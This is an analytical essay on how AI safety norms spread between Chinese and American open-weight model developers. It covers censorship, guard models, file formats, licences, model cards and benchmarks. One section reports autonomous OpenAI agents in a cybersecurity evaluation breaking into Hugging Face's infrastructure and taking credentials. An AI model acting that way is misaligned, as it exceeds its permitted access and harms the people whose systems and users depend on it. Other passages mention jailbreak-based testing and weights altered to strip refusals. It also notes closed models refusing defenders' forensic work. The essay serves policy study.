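Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was more capable but no more cautious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in Chrome, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's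 choice on the target, in any of the tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes switched off the American models' server safeguards to measure their full ability, so the assessment can't show which country's models refuse more often.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it also kept the most sensitive features for vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers already offer special access to researchers who work on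 defensive security. Z.ai may have borrowed the idea from American companies or come up with it independently. NIST records that Z.ai has since released the weights publicly, so a list of vetted partners can't restrict who uses them.

### Political limits

Limits on what a model says about politics are useful for tracing influence, because American developers have no reason to teach a model Beijing's position on Taiwan. If an American derivative repeats it, the position almost certainly came from a Chinese model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Chinese law requires companies to filter content. Whether such limits count as a safety norm is debatable, but they get into the weights the same way as a refusal to help build a bomb.

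In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied how DeepSeek's R1 responds to questions on subjects censored in China. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as harmful and kept only those that R1 would not answer properly, which left about 10,030. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China, without its usual reasoning, instead of refusing.

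R1 had already failed to answer these questions, so the team couldn't use them to measure how often it avoids a subject. To find out, the team generated 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories, and R1 avoided every question in 66 of them. When the team translated the original questions, R1 avoided 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. On the same 10,030 questions, the smaller models gave censored answers to between 0.15 and 0.30 percent. They learned to reason from R1's answers but picked up almost none of its political censorship, probably because very few of the samples were about politics.

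Naseh and colleagues checked this by adding R1's answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 samples and training a Qwen model on it. With thirty such answers, the model gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but the censorship spread to some other political subjects. Distillation can therefore pass on political limits from very few examples, but only if the training set includes such examples.

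Later papers have muddled this result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues as showing that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it, although they found almost none in DeepSeek's own distilled models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits the full R1 and mentions another study that found far more censorship in the distilled Qwen versions. The two studies may have counted different things. The audit found few outright refusals in R1 but many subtler omissions, and counting mainly refusals will miss R1's usual stock answers.

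Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1's limits out of a derivative called R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of a version with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square protests and other sensitive subjects, but a compressed copy refused ten groups of topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service was running the compressed version. This is only one case, but it is worrying for model hubs, where volunteers make most of the compressed copies that people run at home.

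Western developers also limit what their models say. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from all three groups withheld some information, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking fit this pattern. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

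Chinese models other than DeepSeek's also have political limits. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Safety filters that anyone can download

A safety filter, or guard model, is a separate model that classifies a user's request or another model's answer as safe or unsafe. Because a developer has to decide to install one, using a filter from the other country is better evidence of adopting a norm than inheriting a refusal that nobody noticed. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes several of the best-known filters and the models their developers started from.

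| Filter | Released by | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta (United States) | Llama |
| ShieldGemma | Google (United States) | Gemma 2 |
| NemotronGuard | Nvidia (United States) | Llama 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI (United States) | gpt-oss |
| WildGuard | Ai2, a research institute (United States) | Mistral v0.3, from France |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 (United States) | Qwen in one version, from China |
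| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3 |

The risk categories in Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard overlap heavily. One version of Llama Guard 3 has 13, based on a list from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). Qwen3Guard has nine. Both cover violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, and intellectual property. Llama Guard 3 also has separate categories for hate, defamation, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. Qwen3Guard puts hate and defamation under "unethical acts".

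Qwen3Guard also has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which the Qwen Team defines as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard's nearest equivalent covers only false information about elections. The effect of Qwen3Guard's category depends heavily on who decides what is false. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to label examples for the filter's training, so those models' political limits could have passed into the filter.

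The main innovation in Alibaba's filter is a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. To create it, the Qwen Team trained a strict filter and a lenient one on half of the data, used both to label the other half, and marked the cases where they disagreed as controversial. Users decide whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, so a bank and a games company, or companies in two countries, could use the same filter with different standards.

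The Qwen Team borrowed much of its testing from the United States. It generally followed WildGuard's set-up for English and compared Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and other American filters. Some of the material in that set-up originally came from China, including BeaverTails, a Peking University dataset. On English requests, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 score of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for the Qwen-based PolyGuard (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). But the Qwen Team used whichever of the model's two settings scored better on each benchmark. With either setting used throughout, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly behind PolyGuard.

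Researchers elsewhere have also used Qwen3Guard. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses it to judge answers, and *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps its categories and those of ten other filters, including some made by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, to a single list. These research uses are not evidence that an American company screens its customers' requests with Qwen3Guard, or that a Chinese company does so with Llama Guard.

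Filters can also shape another model's weights. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's judgements as feedback while training another model, which made that model safer without making it less helpful. A developer who did this with a foreign filter would train that filter's definition of harm into the new model. However, *TRACE* reports that NemotronGuard, PolyGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard can all apply categories that the user writes, so a company can now use one of these filters without accepting its maker's list of risks.

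### Whose defaults spread now

Alibaba's choices probably reach more developers than any other company's, because Qwen is now the usual starting point for new derivatives. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much American use of Chinese open models is hard to track, and warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how the models behave. The committee's chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment and clearly want to limit them, but Kimi K2 Thinking's much stronger censorship in Chinese is an example of the differences they describe.

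None of the CAISI evaluations described above tested how a Qwen model responds to hijacking or harmful requests, and CAISI included one only in its comparison of political censorship. The best official evidence about the safety of Chinese weights therefore concerns DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, while developers build mostly on Alibaba's Qwen models. Han and Takahashi's four small Qwen derivatives are limited evidence about such a large family.

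An American company that switches from Llama to Qwen would get many of the same refusals. Naseh and colleagues found that large companies' models consistently refuse to help with weapons, cyberattacks and the sexual abuse of children, wherever their developers are based. Chinese weights can hardly spread these norms to American developers, who already follow them. The political limits are distinctively Chinese, and Perplexity removed them.

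Most developers will not go to that trouble, and some will pass on limits they never noticed, which spreads a default rather than a norm. Weights also matter less to safety when the model acts as an agent. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the system around the model, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The company that deploys the agent chooses those settings, which don't come with the downloaded weights.

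## Rules set by file formats, licences and model cards

Model weights on a hub come in a particular file format, usually with a licence and a descriptive page called a model card. Each of these can carry a safety rule, but they need different amounts of agreement. People accept a file format without thinking about it. A licence that bans certain uses works only if users obey it, and a model card is useful only if the developer runs safety tests and publishes the results, including unfavourable ones. Chinese and American developers now largely share a safe file format, while use restrictions have become less common and most model cards contain little about safety.

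### How opening a model file can run hidden code

Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, whose built-in method for saving data is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python runs them when someone opens the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that these instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including the one that passes commands to the operating system. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, describe a model file with a command at the front that deletes everything on the user's computer when the user loads the model.

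Security researchers have warned about the pickle file format since 2011, and attackers have used it on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues describe malicious models there that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to remove this risk. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes are a number that gives the length of the header.
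2. The header is plain text. It lists each block of weights with its name and number type. In the file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one entry is named "h.10.ln_1.weight" and has the type F32, a 32-bit number, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows.
3. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

A Safetensors file contains no instructions, so the program that loads it has nothing to run. The file also can't store a model's structure, so developers have to put that somewhere else. Some ship Python code beside the weights, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines how that code can still run when someone loads the model. The weights are safe to open, but a user who lets the accompanying code run is still trusting whoever wrote it.

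### How safetensors became the default

Hugging Face ordered an outside audit of safetensors together with the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) by the security firm Trail of Bits, two of the firm's consultants reviewed the code for a week in March 2023. They found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, but they did find that someone could craft a file that was valid in two formats at once. The developers fixed this problem.

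After the audit, the three organisations decided to make safetensors their default. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes the plan for Hugging Face's Transformers library, which would first install safetensors automatically and later save models in that format by default.

Hugging Face built a tool that makes a safetensors copy of an older model and proposes it to the model's owner. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated the format and were still active in 2024. They found 418 recorded changes in which owners had added safetensors files, and 95.7 percent of these accepted the tool's proposal. Across about 35,000 repositories on the hub, owners had accepted 13.9 percent of the proposals and left 83.5 percent unanswered. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so some owners probably never noticed the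 proposal.

Pickle files are less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained one. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3 percent of equally popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier sample includes old models, whose owners usually kept the pickle file after adding a safetensors one. But they suggest that most people who upload a popular model today no longer use pickle at all. The exceptions include models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

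The large Chinese laboratories have switched too. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 are all on Hugging Face as safetensors files. The format came from Hugging Face, an American company, and Chinese developers adopted it because they share its hub and tools. Independent invention can't explain the match, since no one would arrive by chance at the same eight-byte number followed by the same kind of header. The switch is the clearest example so far of a safety default moving from one country to the other.

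### Speed or safety

It is much less clear whether Chinese laboratories adopted safetensors for safety, because the format has practical advantages. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that the main programs for running language models support it directly, so a laboratory that wants people to use its model on release day has a good reason to choose it. It also loads quickly. EleutherAI advertised loading about 100 times faster on ordinary processors, though *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured a speedup of only 1.24 to 1.87 times across 11 models.

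Casey and colleagues read hundreds of developers' discussions about the format. Many of the developers knew about pickle's dangers and wanted to avoid them, but one told a sceptical colleague that the point was "not so much" the precaution as the faster loading. Hugging Face's own staff, who had made security the purpose of the format, accepted 93 percent of the proposals they received from the conversion tool, while other developers left 84 percent of theirs open.

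*Anatomy* found that pickle saves large files 1.26 to 1.51 times faster than safetensors. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the difference is under eight seconds per save. A laboratory could also save in pickle during training and convert the finished model to safetensors for publication.

Developers have been less willing to accept safety measures that disrupt their work. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader that blocks unapproved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model that wouldn't load this way. Some library developers responded by turning the restriction off for their users.

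Hugging Face no longer controls the safetensors format alone. In April 2026 it moved the format to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which now holds the trademark and the code repository, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Nvidia would therefore not acquire the format by buying Hugging Face, which should make it easier for a Chinese company to keep using safetensors if its relations with the hub's owner worsen.

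### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A licence can set much more demanding rules than a file format because it can forbid certain uses of a model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, let anyone use, change and pass on the work for almost any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out any licence that discriminates between fields of use, so a licence that bans weapons research isn't open source by that standard.

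Some AI developers use licences to restrict what people can do with their models. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lists forbidden uses. Meta attached an acceptable use policy to the licence for Llama. The Llama licence also has a commercial restriction, which requires services with more than 700 million users to get Meta's permission.

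| Model | Licence | Where the forbidden uses appear |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (BigScience) | OpenRAIL-M | In the licence |
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own | In a policy that is part of the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own | In a separate policy |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Not in the licence |
| Some DeepSeek models | DeepSeek's own | In an attachment to the licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Not in the licence |
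| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | On a website that the model cards don't mention |

DeepSeek's own licence has an attached list of use restrictions that resembles the RAIL approach, so a Chinese laboratory had apparently adopted a norm that BigScience promoted with Hugging Face's backing. But DeepSeek dropped the restrictions when it released R1, its most famous model, under the MIT licence in January 2025. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* describes its terms as close to MIT's.

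*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent of them. Only 21.2 percent came with an acceptable use policy, mostly as part of a custom licence like Meta's. Alibaba's Qwen models, all permissively licensed, made up 19.2 percent of the 500 and nearly a third of those under permissive licences.

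Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen. Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, and someone who downloads Qwen has no particular reason to know it exists. Even a user who found it could point out that the Apache licence had already granted broad rights without such conditions.

Other Chinese laboratories have made similar choices. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence. Moonshot modified the MIT licence for Kimi K2, but only to require that very large commercial products display the model's name, which has nothing to do with safety.

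China is only partly responsible for the move towards permissive licences. Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, and the first model from the French company Mistral both came out under Apache 2.0 in 2023. European law also gives developers a reason to drop restrictions. The AI Act requires them to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, but Chae and colleagues explain that it generally exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they are large enough to pose systemic risk. A developer who adds a list of forbidden uses may lose that exemption. Still, OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 when it returned to open weights in 2025, partly in response to Chinese competition, so Chinese laboratories have probably added to the pressure on American ones to drop restrictions.

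### Llama and the Chinese military

When a developer drops its use restrictions, the loss of safety depends on whether anyone was obeying them. The best-known test is ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot that researchers built on Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the case for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, after reading a paper from that June. Six researchers from three institutions wrote the paper, and two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer commanders' questions.

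Meta's terms banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised, but didn't dispute that it had happened. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company with military ties, used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

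The papers are good evidence that Chinese military researchers used Llama, but not that the army relies on it. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT was able to do, and its developers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of language models. (Reuters also identifies the model as Llama 2 and dates its release to February 2023, which was when Meta released the first Llama, so there is some doubt about the version.)

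Meta's main change after the report was to allow more military use. In the same month, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Llama was available to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, wrote that by September 2025 Meta had extended access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

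Clegg doesn't mention ChatBIT, and Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its systems by the time of the announcement, so Meta must have been planning the change before Reuters published. But the change turned a general ban on military use into something closer to a ban on military use by countries outside the American alliance system. A Chinese laboratory might have adopted the general ban as a safety norm, but it has no reason to adopt a rule that favours the armed forces of China's rival.

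Meta also had no practical way to stop the Chinese researchers, who already had the weights. The legal position is weak too. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user can only reach through a link, and that AI weights may not qualify for copyright, on which open-source licences depend. They still want developers to keep use policies, because a policy can create shared expectations and give a hub grounds to remove a model. That is a reasonable hope for companies that care about their reputation, but it is hard to see how a use policy would have deterred the Academy of Military Science.

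### What model cards disclose

Model cards began in the United States, where Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed them in 2019. Hugging Face later built them into its hub. Chae and colleagues examined 500 models and found that 498 had a card, including Qwen models, so Chinese developers have also adopted the practice.

Model cards often mention safety but give little detail. Chae and colleagues found that 75.2 percent of the popular models had fields about safety, but those fields often consist of a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without saying what the developer tested or how. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 cards. Over 90 percent described the model's structure and performance, while safety evaluations, bias and limitations were often mentioned but rarely covered in depth.

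Less popular models have less complete documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) automatically extracted information on about 97,900 Hugging Face models and found training datasets for 39 percent, limitations for 17 percent and a safety-risk assessment for 10 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the same method found no statements of intended use, which many model cards include.

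Documentation also seems to be getting worse as the hub grows. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares snapshots of model cards that had a section on risks. In the snapshot up to 2022, that section had no real information in 367 of 4,546 cards (8 percent). In the snapshot up to 2024, it had none in 54,448 of 64,116 (85 percent). The number of cards with some real information still rose, from about 4,200 to 9,700. Standard templates include a section on risks but make it optional to fill in, which probably explains most of the empty ones.

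In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues found that models disclosing available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The fall coincided with the rise of Chinese models, but those models can't be the whole cause, because none of the releases that Mozilla checked came with a full account of its training data.

### Comparing Chinese and American documentation

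Chae and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They counted safety-related words in each model card, using NIST's risk categories, and found more in Meta's and Google's cards than in Qwen's. The count depended on which company wrote the card and not on how popular the model was, so users evidently don't push developers towards fuller documentation by downloading the better documented models.

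The method would give a high score to a long card with a lot of standard legal language and a low score to a short card that links to a detailed technical report. Alibaba's score also doesn't show how other Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, document their models.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades whole companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) placed no Chinese company in the top three, but China's Z.ai and the American company xAI had both shared more about how they assess risks than in the previous edition. The three companies with failing grades in the next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, were xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. A simple ranking of the two countries would therefore hide large differences between companies in the same country.

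The institute's reviewers also praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Chinese law requires both, so these practices are not evidence of influence through a hub, although an American company could still copy them.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card on which developers would report which other models had shaped theirs, for example through distillation. At present, a company that downloads a model usually can't tell whether the model's refusals, or its silence about Taiwan, came from its developer or from somebody else's model. Developers would also report specific results from tests of realistic misuse attempts.

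One objection to the proposal is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, have a poor record of informing people. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are mostly technical people who can use the information. However, the existing cards suggest that developers may not supply it. Hugging Face could easily make a field compulsory, much as it made safetensors the default. But while its software can convert a file without the developer's help, it can't run the developer's safety tests. The 54,448 empty risk sections show that a heading achieves little without those tests.

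### The break-in at Hugging Face

File formats, licences and model cards all depend on the hub delivering what the developer uploaded. In July 2026 an autonomous system of OpenAI's AI agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

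The intruders reached some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials. The company reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

A worse outcome would have harmed both countries. A small number of models account for almost all downloads, so an intruder who altered a few popular files could have reached users everywhere. The safetensors format would have kept hidden code out of those files, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the weights. A model with slightly altered weights would still load normally, and a user who downloaded it might not notice that it had stopped refusing certain requests. Both countries therefore have an interest in the hub's security, although only one of them regulates it.

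Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the break-in after closed models refused to process the attack code. They got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days they estimated it would normally take. Because they ran the model on their own servers, the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's disclosure describes GLM-5.2 only as an open-weight model. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) put its Chinese origin in the headline and reported that the choice of model had drawn more attention than the break-in.

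Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an emergency. A company that picked GLM-5.2 would have to run its own safety tests or rely on CAISI's, since Z.ai published none.

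## Shared benchmarks and testing tools

Most companies that want to check the safety of a model they have downloaded would rather use an existing benchmark than write their own. Developers in China and the United States already share benchmarks for mathematics and coding, but they share fewer for safety, partly because the two countries disagree about which answers are harmful.

### How a safety benchmark works

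A safety benchmark usually consists of a list of prompts, a way of judging the answers and a rule for turning the judgements into a score. The tester sends the model each prompt, such as a request for help making a poison, and saves the answer. A person or another AI model then marks the answer as harmful or acceptable. Because a benchmark may have thousands of prompts, testers often use a model, such as the filters that Meta and Alibaba publish. The score is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of attempts, so a model that gives 30 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts has a rate of 3 percent.

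The rate of harmful answers depends on how strict the judge is and how hard the tester tries to trick the model. CAISI's 94 percent for DeepSeek's R1-0528, for instance, came from prompts that included a jailbreak. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Careful testers therefore also count how many harmless requests the model refuses.

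The list of harms can matter even more than the judge. In this invented example, two models each answer 300 prompts, and the table gives the number of harmful answers.

| Prompts (100 of each) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 4 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | 30 |
| Forbidden political content | 60 | 5 |

Suppose one country's tester has a risk list that covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Model A gives harmful answers in 10 of 200 attempts (5 percent) and Model B in 40 of 200 (20 percent). Another country's tester has a list that covers weapons and political content. On that list, Model A gives harmful answers in 64 of 200 attempts (32 percent) and Model B in 15 of 200 (7.5 percent). The first tester would recommend Model A and the second Model B, although they used the same judge and neither made a mistake. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of harm would solve much of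 the problem, since readers could ignore the harms they don't care about.

Some benchmarks measure a model's ability to do harm rather than its willingness. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. A high score is a warning, but the tester still needs to find out whether the model would use the skill to help a criminal.

### What each country counts as harmful

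MLCommons, the industry consortium whose list of harms Meta adapted for Llama Guard 3, runs a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025) divides the benchmark's 12 categories of harm into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that could kill indiscriminately. The non-physical hazards are non-violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last group covers answers that are harmful only in some settings, which are sexual content and specialised advice such as medical guidance.

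MLCommons first wrote its AILuminate benchmark in English and later worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese version. A Chinese company can run the test in its own language, but because the Chinese version uses the same categories as the English one, the company can't use the result to show that it complies with Chinese law.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a standard on generative AI services in 2024 that lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes subverting state power and damaging the national image as well as terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical information.

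The standard calculates scores the same way as a Western benchmark but adds pass marks. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. Its model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Because each company writes its own questions, two companies that both score 93 percent may not have equally safe models.

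TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers more risks than the first version but has no legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out that the second version kept the Communist Party's focus on "information content" but added worries about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They think it may preview future standards and possibly regulations.

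| Harm | AILuminate | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and pornography | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 standard |
| Hate or discrimination | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 standard |
| Privacy, reputation and intellectual property | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 standard |
| Child sexual exploitation | Yes, as its own category | No separate category in the 2024 standard |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | In Framework 2.0 |
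| Subverting the state or damaging its image | No | Yes, in the 2024 standard |
| Loss of human control over AI | No | In Framework 2.0 |

The two lists overlap on ordinary crime and offensive content. They differ most on politics, which only the Chinese standard treats as a harm in itself. AILuminate omits loss of control because it tests chatbots' answers, and American companies test for loss of control in other ways.

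The TC260 standard also shows how a norm can be dropped. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 update mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left it out. Framework 2.0, which is voluntary, mentions such weapons again.

TC260 replaced that framework with a third version on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and wider effects that follow. It also has an appendix on managing AI agents, and its preface warns that systems which improve themselves could develop faster than people can predict or control. The document includes a full English translation, so TC260 evidently wants foreign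 readers.

### Overlap in policy documents

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure how much the two countries agree about AI risks in general. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers who read both languages marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, collecting 430 quotations. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries overlapped on each topic and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

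| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

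The moderate rating for model evaluations hides a large difference in what the two countries test. Both governments want companies to put their models through standardised tests before release, but the Chinese tests concentrated on politically sensitive content and the American ones on abilities that matter to national security. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed those questions as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An American tester would want to know whether the model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model could therefore pass the Chinese test by avoiding banned phrases and still fail the American one.

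The American side of the study is badly out of date. Documents from the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and many of them come from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that policy documents may not show what companies do in practice.

Overlap alone isn't evidence of influence, but the study contains a little evidence of contact. A white paper from the Chinese company Tencent refers to American model evaluations, and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the safety pledges that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

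CAICT has since moved closer to American practice. In February 2026 it expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most advanced models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. Companies register their models for the tests, and CAICT publishes the results and awards certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, which they usually don't get from publishing a safety score on a model card.

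### Who uses whose tests

The United States and China share nearly all their benchmarks and testing tools for general ability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French) on the same tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, including HumanEval, a coding benchmark that OpenAI wrote. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 86.7 percent. Neither company needed persuading to accept an American school competition as a standard, because good scores attract customers and correct answers in mathematics are the same in both countries.

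Developers have much less to gain from safety scores. Alibaba's Qwen team did compare its safety filter with American ones on mostly American tests, but safety is that product's purpose. Laboratories in both countries also test for bias, though the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledges that its models may miss biases that matter outside China. The CAISI assessment showed that Z.ai had published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

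Some Western companies are reluctant too. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index didn't answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They were China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, xAI, and France's Mistral. Z.ai answered, and the Future of Life Institute judged it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

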